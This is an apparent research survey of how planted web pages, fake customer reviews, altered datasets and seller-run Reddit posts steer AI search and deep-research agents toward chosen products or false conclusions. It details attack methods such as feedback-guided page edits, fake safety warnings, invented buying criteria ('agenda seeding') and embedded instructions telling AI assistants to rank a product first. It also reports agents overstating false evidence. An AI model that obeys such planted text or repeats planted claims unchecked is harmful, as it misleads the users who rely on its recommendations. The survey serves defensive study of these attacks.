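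*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker up to 20 attempts per question, compared with one in SearchGEO. The method saves the pages that Claude found for a travel or restaurant question and edits one of them to promote a real business. One model proposes an edit, the target model answers from the saved pages, and a judge model reports the business's rank in the answer. The first model revises the edit based on that rank until the business reaches first place or the attempts run out.

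The method put the business first in 62 of 124 trials (50%) on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. With the unedited pages, the business never came first in 160 runs. The 124 trials came from two stages. In the first, the researchers tried every kind of edit on two questions and succeeded in 40 of 92 trials. In the second, they tried only the most successful kinds on two new questions and succeeded in 22 of 32.

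This is compatible with SearchGEO's 0% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 for several reasons, the most important of which is probably the number of attempts. In the first stage, success on Sonnet 5 grew as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 39.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 47.8 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 60.9 | 26.1 |

The first-attempt rates are close to those in SearchGEO, which were 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 and zero for Sonnet 4.6. The close match for Haiku is partly luck, since the tests measure different things. Even if an attack worked only 1.1% of the time, which zero successes in 264 cases cannot rule out, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed in 20% of trials (1 − 0.989²⁰). Caville and colleagues did not compare their method with 20 attempts without feedback, so it is unknown how much the feedback helped.

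The promoted businesses were also real, and the edited page already mentioned them, which made the recommendations less suspicious than ones for a brand that exists only on the attacker's pages. Because the set of sources was fixed, Claude could not search for contrary evidence, and the attacker could tailor the edit to the exact pages it would compete with. Sonnet 5 is also a different version from Sonnet 4.6, and no one has run both through the same test.

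One trial shows how the feedback changed the answers. A wildlife tour operator began outside Sonnet 5's top three, received an honourable mention after the first edit, reached second place on the seventh attempt and came first on the ninth. The answer that placed it second attributed an invented ranking to the business, using the words "markets itself as", but the answer that placed it first stated that ranking as fact.

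When successful edits were tested in ten fresh runs each, the business stayed first in 94% of runs on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. An attacker could therefore test edits privately and publish only the final version, although these runs used the same saved pages and a live search might return different ones. On the one question with results in both directions, edits developed against Sonnet always worked on Haiku, while those developed against Haiku worked on Sonnet in 17.5% of runs.

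The edited pages came from businesses' own websites or from independent blogs or guides, and some edits changed parts of the page that a commenter cannot edit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about site owners than about people who post on forums.

### Planted customer reviews

In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested attacks using text that any customer could post. They asked six models 50 questions about each of ten types of travel service, such as surf schools or taxi drivers, and gave them a page of reviews and listings for that type. A quarter of the reviews were fake and promoted a fictitious company. The attack succeeded if the model made that company its main or only recommendation.

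The fake reviews compared the quality of the services, claimed an official endorsement, or warned of a danger at competing businesses. The table gives each approach's success rate in percent.

| Model | Comparison | Official endorsement | Safety warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73.5 | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9 | 78.9 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 85.5 | 76.3 | 74.9 |
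| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5 | 75.3 | 74.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.6 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 22.5 |

Simple praise was much less effective. In a control test, the same number of fake reviews that only praised the company succeeded in 6.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% without any fake reviews. Reviews evidently worked much better when they gave a reason to choose the company over its competitors.

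Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted best, but the attack success rate depended heavily on the type of service. The safety-warning attack succeeded in 22.5% of cases on average across all ten types, but in 52.7% of cases in a separate run on jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours.

Four fake reviews on a page of 120 worked almost as often as 32, succeeding in 74% of cases compared with 78%, though this test covered only one type of service. Fake upvotes changed success rates by at most 7 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Votes may matter more in a system like Reddit Answers, which selects among comments, because the models Zendel and colleagues tested received every review on the page.

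*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can distinguish fake reviews from real ones, so filtering them out by their text would be difficult. Planted reviews also have greater consequences when an agent can spend money. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes a test case in which a planted review counts as successful only if the agent buys the product it recommends.

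Zendel and colleagues also put a page with fake safety warnings on their own website and asked four commercial browser assistants for a recommendation, 20 times each. Brave's assistant and Microsoft Edge with Copilot recommended the fictitious company every time, Perplexity's Comet did so in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser did so in 20%. The assistants read the page that the user had open, so the page did not have to turn up in a search.

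These rates may not apply to the latest models. The model comparisons by Zendel and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Luo and Chen, Paeng, and Caville and colleagues include no model from the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 series. A newer model may well resist better, but its predecessor's score can't reliably predict this, because the same four models ranked in reverse order in two different tests.

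A search step lowered the success rate. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received the page of taxi or jeep-tour reviews directly, safety warnings succeeded in 98% of cases. When a search tool picked the pages from a small collection, the rate was 49–66% in runs where it returned an altered page, because the model also saw clean pages. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 1% to 57%, depending mostly on how often the search tool returned an altered page.

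## Tests of whole research runs with planted pages

Most of the model comparisons ended after a model read a fixed set of pages or made a few searches. A deep-research agent keeps searching, which can dilute a planted claim or spread it. Luo and colleagues tested this in 3,520 simulated research runs, which they report alongside their survey.

### Planted praise and a planted buying criterion

The runs took place in a closed collection of pages, where the researchers knew the right answer. They invented five products for each of 20 real product categories, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, and scored each product on four ordinary criteria. In each category, the correct choice was the product that led on three of the four criteria, and the attacker's product was the third best.

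A language model wrote 18 honest pages per category, including four forum threads. A sparse version kept only six of the 18 pages, to imitate a subject that few people discuss. The agent searched in three rounds. It started with three queries, then took notes on the results and wrote follow-up queries. After the last round, it wrote a short report that ranked all five products. Without an attack, it put the correct product first in every run.

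The attacker could add three pages on three new websites, in one of these forms:

- **Praise:** an expert review, a comparison and a forum thread, all claiming that the attacker's product is the best overall.
- **Praise with an instruction:** the same pages, each with a sentence asking AI assistants to rank the product first.
- **A new criterion:** a buying guide that introduces an invented measurement, plus a laboratory report and a technical explainer in which the attacker's product leads on it. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding.

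The table gives the percentage of reports that ranked each product first. Every figure comes from 100 runs.

| Planted pages | Attacker's product, full collection | Attacker's product, sparse collection | Correct product, full collection | Correct product, sparse collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Praise | 0 | 6 | 98 | 93 |
| Praise with an instruction | 5 | 1 | 94 | 98 |
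| New criterion | 16 | 28 | 80 | 64 |

The praise attack hardly changed the agent's recommendation, even though the agent read at least one of the praise pages in every run and cited one in at least 98% of reports. Citation rate would therefore greatly overstate the attack's success.

This is consistent with the poisoning experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which planted praise often got an invented product into the report. They counted mentions, but here every report ranked all five products, so the attack had to lift the attacker's product above rivals that got more favorable coverage on most of the other pages.

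One run on portable power stations shows how the new criterion bypassed those pages. The planted buying guide agreed with the honest reviews about which models were good and never named the attacker's product, Ampere Flow. It also described a "Transient Load Stability Index" (TLSI), which it said most reviews overlook. The agent, running on the model Kimi-K3, found the guide and the explainer with its first, general queries. In the second round, it searched for TLSI and found the laboratory report, in which Ampere Flow led by a wide margin. Its final report ranked Ampere Flow first, although a rival called Wattix Grid led on three of the four ordinary criteria and Ampere Flow led on none.

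### Why honest pages did not outvote the criterion

A page that calls Ampere Flow the best power station contradicts most other pages on the subject, and the models followed the majority. But TLSI does not exist, so no honest reviewer has measured it and no page contradicts the TLSI figures. When the agent looks up the term, it finds only pages the attacker wrote, so a search that appears to check the figures returns more of the same evidence.

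The point can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose a buyer scores each product on several criteria and adds up the scores. A new criterion puts the attacker's product ahead when

**weight of the new criterion × the product's lead on it > the product's total deficit on the ordinary criteria.**

If Ampere Flow trails by three points on the other criteria combined and leads by six on TLSI, it wins once TLSI counts for more than half as much as an ordinary criterion. The six-point lead comes from the laboratory report, and the case for giving TLSI that much weight comes from the buying guide. Honest reviews can affect only the three-point deficit on the other criteria.

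The inequality helps explain why the models differed, though they did not calculate such a score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussed the invented measurement in all of its reports but gave it almost no weight, putting the attacker's product first in only 2.5% of runs on the full collection and 7.5% on the sparse one. Qwen3.8-Flash put the product first in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, and Kimi-K3 in 30% of both. All three had resisted plain praise about equally well, so a model's resistance to advertising is a poor predictor of whether it will question a criterion.

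More searching seems to have made this attack stronger. When Luo and colleagues limited the agent to one round of searching on the full collection, the number of runs in which the attacker's product came first fell from 10 to 5 out of 80, and the share of reports that mentioned the measurement fell from 95% to 65%. The drop in first-place finishes could be chance, but the drop in mentions is large.

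The attack did not always depend on steering the search, though. On the sparse collection, the agent's opening queries already returned the laboratory report or the explainer in 82% of runs. The attacker's product came first in 27.5% of runs on that collection with the buying guide, and in 18.8% without it (Qwen and DeepSeek only).

The gap between praise and the new criterion is more informative than the figures of 16% and 28%, because one model wrote all the honest pages, the collection was tiny, and a simple keyword search made it easy for an unknown website to appear in the results. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which can affect endorsement. In a separate test of planted brands, Bi and colleagues found that reasoning lowered Kimi-K3's endorsement rate from 47.8% to 38.1% of exposed runs.

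The direct evidence on user-generated content here is the forum thread among the praise pages, and that attack mostly failed. A commenter could also mention an invented criterion, but Luo and colleagues did not test this, and the supporting figures would still need a separate page.

### Later searches help if the agent makes them

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much better chance to correct themselves. Its 300 test cases covered advertising, misinformation, bias, harmful advice and prompt injection. Each added one unreliable website, written by a language model, to the end of the agent's first list of search results. All later searches returned only genuine pages.

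The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest set-up, where the system searched once for the user's exact question and the model answered from the results. The model's rate was 77.8% when it could run up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a deep-research set-up that split the question into parts, reviewed the findings and searched again where they fell short.

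The number of searches explains much of that improvement. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a budget of three, six or nine searches and either let it stop early or made it use them all. These are the attack success rates in percent.

| Set-up | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs its own searches and may stop early | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Model runs its own searches and must use them all | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
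| Deep-research set-up, may stop early | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep-research set-up, must use them all | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

A larger budget made no difference to a model that ran its own searches and could stop early. When the same model had to keep searching, it was safer than the deep-research set-up at every budget. So genuine pages weaken the effect of a false one, but an agent that already has an answer may never fetch them.

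Even the lowest of these rates, 36.7%, comes from a test that favoured the agent, because the unreliable website could not reappear in later searches, as a popular forum thread can. Other choices made the test harder. The researchers kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already failed, and they set each threat after the models' training data ended, so that no model could rely on memory. The rates are therefore not estimates for ordinary questions. They also varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running its own searches, failed in 4.6% of cases.

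In the deep-research set-up, GPT-4.1-mini followed injected instructions in 9.4% of cases but repeated planted misinformation in 77.2%.

### A direct answer can end the search

*DRNOISE* (2026) looks more closely at agents that stop early. It contains 100 questions whose correct answers no document states outright. One asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and also delivered all its March shipments on time. An agent can combine certificate records with delivery records to work out that the answer is Brindle Components, and a second set of records leads to the same name. The researchers then added one false document, a short trade review that names a different supplier, and changed nothing else.

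| Model | Correct without the false document (%) | Correct with it (%) | Correct answers that switched to the false one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for four models. The drop for a fifth model, Qwen3-32B, means little because it answered few questions correctly to begin with. The accuracy of MiroFlow, a different research system also running on GPT-5.4, fell from 70% to 22%.

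A possible reason, based on GPT-5.4's search logs, is that the model usually gathered too few records to resolve the conflict. It found at least one true record in all 100 runs with the false document, but its average number of searches dropped from 7.1 to 4.5, and it collected a complete set of records in 16 runs, down from 45. When the researchers gave it all the records together with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly.

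The researchers describe the problem with a model of an idealized agent. Suppose refuting a false claim takes *m* further steps, and the agent gives up and accepts the claim with probability *s* before each one. Then

**Pr(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m.**

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of five steps, it accepts the falsehood 67% of the time, even when it never makes a mistake once it has the evidence. A bigger search budget does not help an agent that has already stopped, which fits the flat 74% in Dong and colleagues' table.

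*DRNOISE* makes the true answer unusually hard to find and the false one unusually easy. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a true report that stated the answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right despite the false document, up from 12 in the comparison run. Searching for a restaurant is more like the run with the true report, because genuine diners name their favourites as plainly as advertisers do. The paper's results matter more for questions whose true answer has to be pieced together, such as whether two supplements are safe to combine.

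*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) and *DRNOISE* together suggest that agents keep looking when they find nothing usable and stop when they find something that looks like an answer. *DeepStress* replaced the search engine with a program that wrote one document for each query, and separately controlled how often the documents looked trustworthy, addressed the query and contained true facts. When one of these properties fell from 100% to 0%, the average cost of a run, which counts both text and searches, nearly doubled. That average covers all three properties, so the rise may be smaller for documents that are relevant but false.

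False documents were also harder to reject than irrelevant ones. The research system DR-Tulu gave confident wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when every document was irrelevant, and in 59.1% when every document was relevant but false.

### What the agent reads last

When a false page appears also affects how well later research can counteract it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) devised one false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. Their program, MisKnow-Agent, produced 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions. One task is to work out how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false documents for this task recommend a nonexistent software feature and claim that 92% of research groups have adopted it.

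The researchers put the documents among the search results of two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each system on three models. They counted a report only if it adopted the false conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or disputed it.

The conclusion was adopted in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first list of search results, and in 85.5% when they appeared only in the last list before writing. Genuine research after the exposure seems to have removed about half of the effect. Among these tests, this is the best evidence that a long run reduces the influence of planted claims.

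Research done after the exposure helped WebThinker more than DeerFlow. After early exposure, WebThinker's average adoption rate was 27.7%, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow, but after late exposure the two were almost equal. WebThinker splits a task into narrower queries and condenses what it reads, while DeerFlow passes documents on more or less whole. Zhu and colleagues suggest that condensing can lose a false claim. If so, part of WebThinker's advantage comes from losing information, and it would presumably lose a true but isolated finding just as easily.

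### Agents rarely looked for independent confirmation

Bi and colleagues measured how often ten agents cross-checked what they read about invented brands while answering 120 shopping questions. They mixed pages about these brands into a collection of 72,039 real pages. They counted a check when an agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. With an ordinary prompt, agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they saw the brand.

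In only six of those runs, the agent first accepted the brand and later made a check of this kind. Six runs are too few to estimate how often a check leads an agent to reverse its decision.

When Bi and colleagues made the false evidence look better supported, the agents' average score for recognizing it as unreliable fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. The average endorsement rate rose much less, from 43% to 51%. Many agents evidently left the brand out without identifying what was wrong with the pages.

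The averages combine models that reacted differently to apparent confirmation. Claude Opus 4.8 had one of the lowest endorsement rates when the claim stood alone, at 29.7%, but its rate rose to 51.6% with apparent confirmation. The rates of Kimi-K3 and MiniMax-M3 fell slightly.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra documents added little. The average adoption rate was 54.7% with one false document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. In SearchGEO, three pages worked about twice as well as one. The results may differ because SearchGEO's pages were of different kinds, while Zhu and colleagues used documents with the same style and the same invented figures.

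The models were able to reject these documents when asked to check them. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check every document, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of the five later ran inside DeerFlow and WebThinker, where they often based reports on these documents when given them during a long task.

### Forum posts were weaker than authoritative pages

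Three of these studies allow a comparison between text that resembles a forum post and text that looks more authoritative. The studies use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Forum-like text | Result (%) | More authoritative text | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, open systems | Social post | 37.5 | Research paper | 61.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research | Social post | 28 | Research paper | 54 |
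| *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 | Anonymous forum post | 54.3 | Trade review | 84.0 |
| Bi and colleagues, average of ten agents | Bare claim, typically a personal or community post | 43 | Page with apparent supporting evidence | 51 |

The informal version was less effective each time, but it was never harmless. A more official source was not always more effective. In *DRNOISE*, an audit report persuaded GPT-5.4 no more often than the trade review did.

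None of the forum-like texts quite matches a stranger's comment. The posts in Zhu and colleagues' comparison appeared under the names of prestigious institutions, because the researchers changed the style but kept the authority high. In a separate comparison, they kept the style of a research paper and lowered the institution's authority, and the average adoption rate in the open systems fell from 61.0% to 46.2%. They did not report results for a casual post from a low-authority source, which is what most planted comments are. The forum post in *DRNOISE* was anonymous but also hedged its claim, so either property could have weakened it. The community posts in Bi and colleagues' test were whole pages, whereas a commenter adds a few lines to a thread full of other opinions.

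Agents also found the planted pages more reliably than they would find most comments. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, the open systems retrieved at least one false document in 72% to 98% of runs. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro, for example, retrieved one in 72.0% of runs and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55.0% of all runs. If it had found the documents in only a fifth of its runs and adopted the conclusion at the same rate, it would have done so in about 15% of all runs.

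Zhu and colleagues could not alter Gemini Deep Research's search results, so they supplied the false pages through the product's interface for local sources and left its web search on. Gemini therefore received the pages much as it would receive material from the user, which it has some reason to trust. The test shows that a commercial agent with web access can still adopt a false conclusion from documents it is given, but it does not estimate how often a stranger's page would reach the agent.

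Gemini was also far more sensitive than the open systems to the source of the documents. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents came from a prestigious institution, and in 8% when they came from an obscure one. The 8% figure is probably closer to how Gemini would treat an unknown author, although those documents still read like research papers.

The remaining tests apply to forum comments only by analogy. Dong and colleagues planted complete websites, and Rousseau and colleagues used a program to write every search result. In their test of trustworthiness, the program attributed documents to websites known for misleading or fake news, but the facts in the documents were true. The research system Search-R1 answered correctly in 78–80% of runs, regardless of how disreputable the sources looked. It ignored the warning signs, but this did no harm in the test because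 the documents were accurate. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini was more cautious and declined to answer in 22.5% of runs instead of 14.0%.

The *DeepStress* results also fit Luo and Chen's finding that a model's own knowledge gives it some protection. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini with medium effort still correctly answered 60% of questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions depend on obscure details, accuracy fell almost to zero for nearly all systems.

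### Altered datasets from strangers

Research agents also download data, and anyone can open an account on a data-sharing platform, as on Reddit. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tests what happens when a stranger uploads an altered copy of a real dataset. The agent analyses the planted data instead of quoting it, so the study is another analogy, but it uses strong commercial models on open-ended research tasks.

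The researchers chose five subjects, including hiring discrimination, the safety of self-driving cars, and immigration and birth rates in Europe. For each, they made two altered datasets that supported opposite false conclusions, and wrote a misleading description to go with them. For example, the real figures on traffic stops in Philadelphia end in 2018, so they added invented figures up to 2024 that showed the share of Black drivers rising in one version and falling in the other. An agent searching for recent data has a good reason to choose an altered version over the real one.

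One researcher altered the data, and another independently wrote the research questions, none of which mentioned a dataset. The files stayed in private storage on four platforms, including GitHub and Kaggle. The agents searched the platforms through a tool that made the private files look public.

| Agent | Runs ending in the false conclusion without any caveat (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 |
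| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.3 |

Across all 450 runs, the agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84%, reached the false conclusion without a caveat in 50%, and noticed the manipulation in 6%. About 59% of the runs that retrieved the dataset therefore reached the false conclusion without a caveat. The direction of the falsehood made no detectable difference. The retrieval rate may be lower on the open web, because the agents in these runs had ready-made tools for searching the four platforms.

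Finding the original data did not reliably help. Some agents retrieved both versions, questioned the methods behind the original and accepted the altered one. Some also strengthened the false evidence, for instance by calling an altered dataset a pre-registered study, though its description never said so. When prompts asked for a critical analysis, the attack succeeded less often, but agents did not detect the manipulation more often. They seem only to have chosen the altered dataset less often.

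In an interview for Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet*, Gyevnár said it was hard to estimate how likely such fraud is to distort science on a large scale. He was also not very optimistic that anyone could always identify the affected studies afterwards, because every publication would have to say exactly which data it used and how.

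## Reports from Reddit and other live platforms

While researchers tested planted text in simulations and closed collections of pages, sellers were posting on Reddit itself to try to influence AI answers. Moderators, journalists and marketers have described many such attempts, but they can rarely show whether a particular post influenced an answer.

In the best-known case of a forum post reaching an AI answer, Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce in 2024. Help Net Security traces the advice to an old joke on Reddit, which was not intended as an attack. The poisoning attempts reported in 2026 are deliberate.

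### Peptide sellers in r/biohackers

The subreddit r/biohackers covers supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026, its volunteer moderators announced limits on posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They wrote that companies selling these products were using the community for AI-engine optimization, another name for GEO.

PPC Land's *peptide brands are gaming reddit to steer chatgpt and google answers* (2026) describes two tactics that moderators saw. In the simpler one, a brand's account or a paid individual recommends a product in a comment. One moderator considered this ordinary marketing and did not much mind it.

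The other tactic takes more planning. An agency posts a vague question on which almost every member has an opinion, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. The question draws many genuine replies, and the agency then places mentions of its client among them. The moderator believes the genuine replies make AI systems more likely to use the thread. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' simulation looked for a thread that agents already retrieved, whereas the agency tries to create one.

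The accounts are hard to recognize because their operators first "warm them up" by posting on unrelated subjects. A moderator later sent 404 Media an example, which the moderator attributed to the makers of the app PepPal Peptide Dose Tracker. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol and attached screenshots from the app. The thread then drew comments, some of them from bots, according to the moderator. The poster then added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking for it.

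The moderators now confine both subjects to "megathreads", which each collect a week's discussion on one page. They told 404 Media that they had first tried using Reddit's own tools in many ways. They also worried that stricter policing would punish honest members, and that a careless seller's product would hurt someone. Some people asking about these compounds are teenagers who want to grow taller.

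The limits apply to new posts, so older threads remain available to search engines and AI systems. Attackers could therefore still use the method in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which altered pages that already ranked well. The megathreads may still help a little, because a search snippet shows too little of a long page to include most comments.

The evidence linking these posts to AI answers is weak. The moderators inferred the sellers' purpose from how the threads developed and from what they knew of the marketing industry. One firm, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents" that publish Reddit posts to improve clients' visibility in AI answers. But PPC Land's detailed account includes no ChatGPT or Google answer that repeats one of the r/biohackers posts. The PepPal thread would also have made sense as an advertisement aimed at its readers.

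*AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states as fact that the campaign distorts AI answers. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is not independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues' simulation with supplement questions does not confirm the claim either, because it estimates only what such posts could do.

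### How moderators recognize planted comments

Similar promotion has appeared in communities on other subjects. In August 2026, The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* described a thread in r/SkincareAddiction, which has more than a million weekly visitors. A user had asked about an acne spray. The account Primary-Taro4254 replied that it had not tried that one but liked a similar spray from Honeydew Labs. The reply mentioned the Honeydew Labs spray's concentration and its acceptance by the National Eczema Association.

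The account had posted similar praise in other skincare communities and in threads about unrelated products. A member noticed and warned the others. A moderator then acted against the account and set up a filter that holds any post about the brand for review. Honeydew Labs did not respond to The Verge, and nobody has established who ran the account. The comment resembles the fake reviews that worked best in Zendel and colleagues' tests. Those reviews gave a comparison or an official endorsement as a reason to choose the product.

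Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can hardly tell a planted recommendation from a real one by its text. The Verge's examples suggest that they often rely on the account's history instead. Moderators of the music community r/indieheads found four accounts within a week that they believe belonged to record labels, because the accounts posted only about those labels' artists.

A moderator of the weight-loss community r/loseit also looks at how posts are worded. He says ordinary people may not even name the brand of their new smartwatch, while advertisers use the exact name, add keywords and stay positive. Advertisers cannot easily leave out the exact name, because the attack only works if an agent repeats it. But moderators have very little to notice when a seller posts a single sentence from an account with a normal history.

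Reddit lets users hide their posting history, which makes accounts harder to check. According to PPC Land's *reddit at 21 huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*, moderators have seen bot farms use this option to avoid detection.

Filtering by brand also blocks honest customers. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that she has become more suspicious of small brands, although she would like to see more of them succeed. Other communities have narrower rules. For instance, r/FoodNYC's self-promotion rules specifically mention brands that comment on old posts, the method Zhang and colleagues simulated for restaurants in Austin.

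Some of this activity may have nothing to do with AI. The Verge could not tell whether the record labels wanted to reach chatbots or music fans. The r/indieheads moderators responded by letting labels take part under a verified identity, and dozens have signed up. Axios reports that companies such as Sonos and General Motors also answer customers on Reddit under their own names. An agent may repeat these companies' posts too, but readers who follow the citation can see who wrote them.

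### Planted claims that reached a live answer

The clearest demonstrations in live products, such as the televised investigation with the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker, used whole websites. PPC Land also mentions a 2025 experiment that changed answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity using pages on expired domains, web addresses that their previous owners had given up. The domains had a "Domain Rating" below 5 out of 100, meaning few established sites linked to them. PPC Land does not report how many attempts failed.

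The nearest research precedent for poisoning through forum posts is a 2025 study that Luo and colleagues describe, in which posts led commercial agents to malicious websites. The study tested whether agents visited those sites, not what they recommended in a report.

Most other claims that Reddit posts reach AI answers come from people who sell that service. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM promotes brands in AI answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT has cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day of their creation (published in The Star as *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026). Her claim is advertising, and it concerns citations, not recommendations.

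Ahmed also admitted that Reddit has removed some of the same posts. This part is easier to believe, because it does not help her sell anything. Her solution is to keep publishing, so that new posts replace the ones that disappear. A rough calculation shows why that could work:

**posts online at one time = posts published per day × average number of days each stays up.**

As a hypothetical example, if an agency publishes one post a day and moderators remove each after three days on average, about three are online at any time. A search engine that takes a day to index each post could still return about two of them. To counter a strategy like this, moderators have to remove posts before search engines index them.

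Some of Ahmed's customers avoid outside moderators by creating and moderating their own subreddits on their niche. This undermines a safeguard that research agents depend on. Triedman told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the moderators of sites such as Reddit, and in these subreddits the advertisers are the moderators. However, a new subreddit lacks the search ranking of an established thread, so the seller still has to get agents to retrieve the subreddit's pages.

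The money in this industry is good evidence of motive. Profound, a marketing firm focused on AI answers, was valued at more than $1 billion after a February 2026 funding round, The Star reports. PPC Land reports that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in January documented companies paying specialists to influence ChatGPT's product recommendations. But clients may be getting very little for their money. Google's John Mueller warned in 2025 that the people pushing new acronyms such as GEO and AEO hardest were probably "just making spam and scamming".

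A success story is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If an agency published 200 posts and ChatGPT cited five, the agency could truthfully show a client five successes without mentioning the other 195. To the client, that 2.5% success rate would look much like a rate of 50%. Outsiders also cannot tell how many people received an answer that drew on a planted post, because the same question can produce different answers and only the AI companies hold the full records.

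### What Reddit removes

Reddit publishes large enforcement figures, but they do not measure how long a planted comment survives. The first four rows below come from Reddit's transparency report. The last three come from Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, which covers a July 2026 announcement.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments created | 2.2 billion | July–December 2025 |
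| Posts and comments removed, or deleted by their authors | 154.2 million | July–December 2025 |
| Posts and comments removed by moderators | Over 81 million | July–December 2025 |
| Share of moderators' removals made by automated tools | 68.6% | July–December 2025 |
| Spam posts and comments caught | About 25,000 a day | Early 2026 |
| Spam views prevented | 23 million a day | Early 2026 |
| Inauthentic votes revoked | Nearly 2 million a day | Early 2026 |

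About 7% of what people posted on Reddit in the second half of 2025 was removed. Much of that was not advertising, since moderators also remove off-topic or badly formatted posts. Spam accounted for 54% of removals by Reddit's own staff and systems.

Users created about 12 million posts and comments a day in early 2026, and the 25,000 spam items caught each day equal roughly 0.2% of that total. That could mean spam is rare or that most of it gets through. A better estimate would require checking a random sample of the posts that stayed up, and even then a well-written planted comment might pass for a genuine one.

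Reddit also announced that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. Engadget reports this as a fall in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, while The Star reports it as a fall from a year earlier. The Star is probably right, because Kumari quotes Reddit's wording as "year-on-year" in *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*. Reddit attributes the growth in detected spam to better tools, not to a meaningful increase in spam.

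The company now uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype", starting when someone creates an account. It acts less than five seconds after detecting a violation, according to Engadget. That figure doesn't include how long a comment stays up before detection, which is the delay that matters for a planted recommendation.

Since April 2026, permitted automated accounts on Reddit have carried an "[App]" label, and Reddit asks suspicious accounts to prove that a human runs them. It also prohibits people from using scripts or AI to create accounts in bulk. These measures make large campaigns harder, but they don't prevent a restaurant owner from planting a sentence through one ordinary account.

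A deleted comment may persist elsewhere, although Reddit's rules forbid apps to display or store content after its author deletes it. The published summary of the rule does not mention content that moderators remove, so the rule may not cover most planted comments.

### Wikipedia, Google and OpenAI

Brands are also flooding Wikipedia with promotional material for AI systems to find, according to 404 Media. The evidence is less detailed than for Reddit and doesn't show how many such edits there are or how quickly editors reverse them. Kumari reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warned in its 2025–26 plan about the growth of low-quality AI-generated content online and called reliable, community-made information a "precious commodity".

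Google changed its spam policies in May 2026 to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode explicitly, PPC Land reports. The policy change gives Google a clear basis for acting against planted content, but it does not show how well the company can detect such content. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that its systems can detect low-quality user posts, that Reddit "gets no special preference" in ranking, and that search results have been 99% free of spam for years.

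Even a 1% spam rate would matter to an agent that reads many pages. STORM retrieves an average of about 28 pages per question. If spam were spread evenly across results, an agent retrieving that many would receive at least one spam page in about 25% of runs (1 − 0.99²⁸). The real figure for planted comments could be much lower or higher, because spam is not spread evenly and Google may not count a fake customer's polite recommendation as spam.

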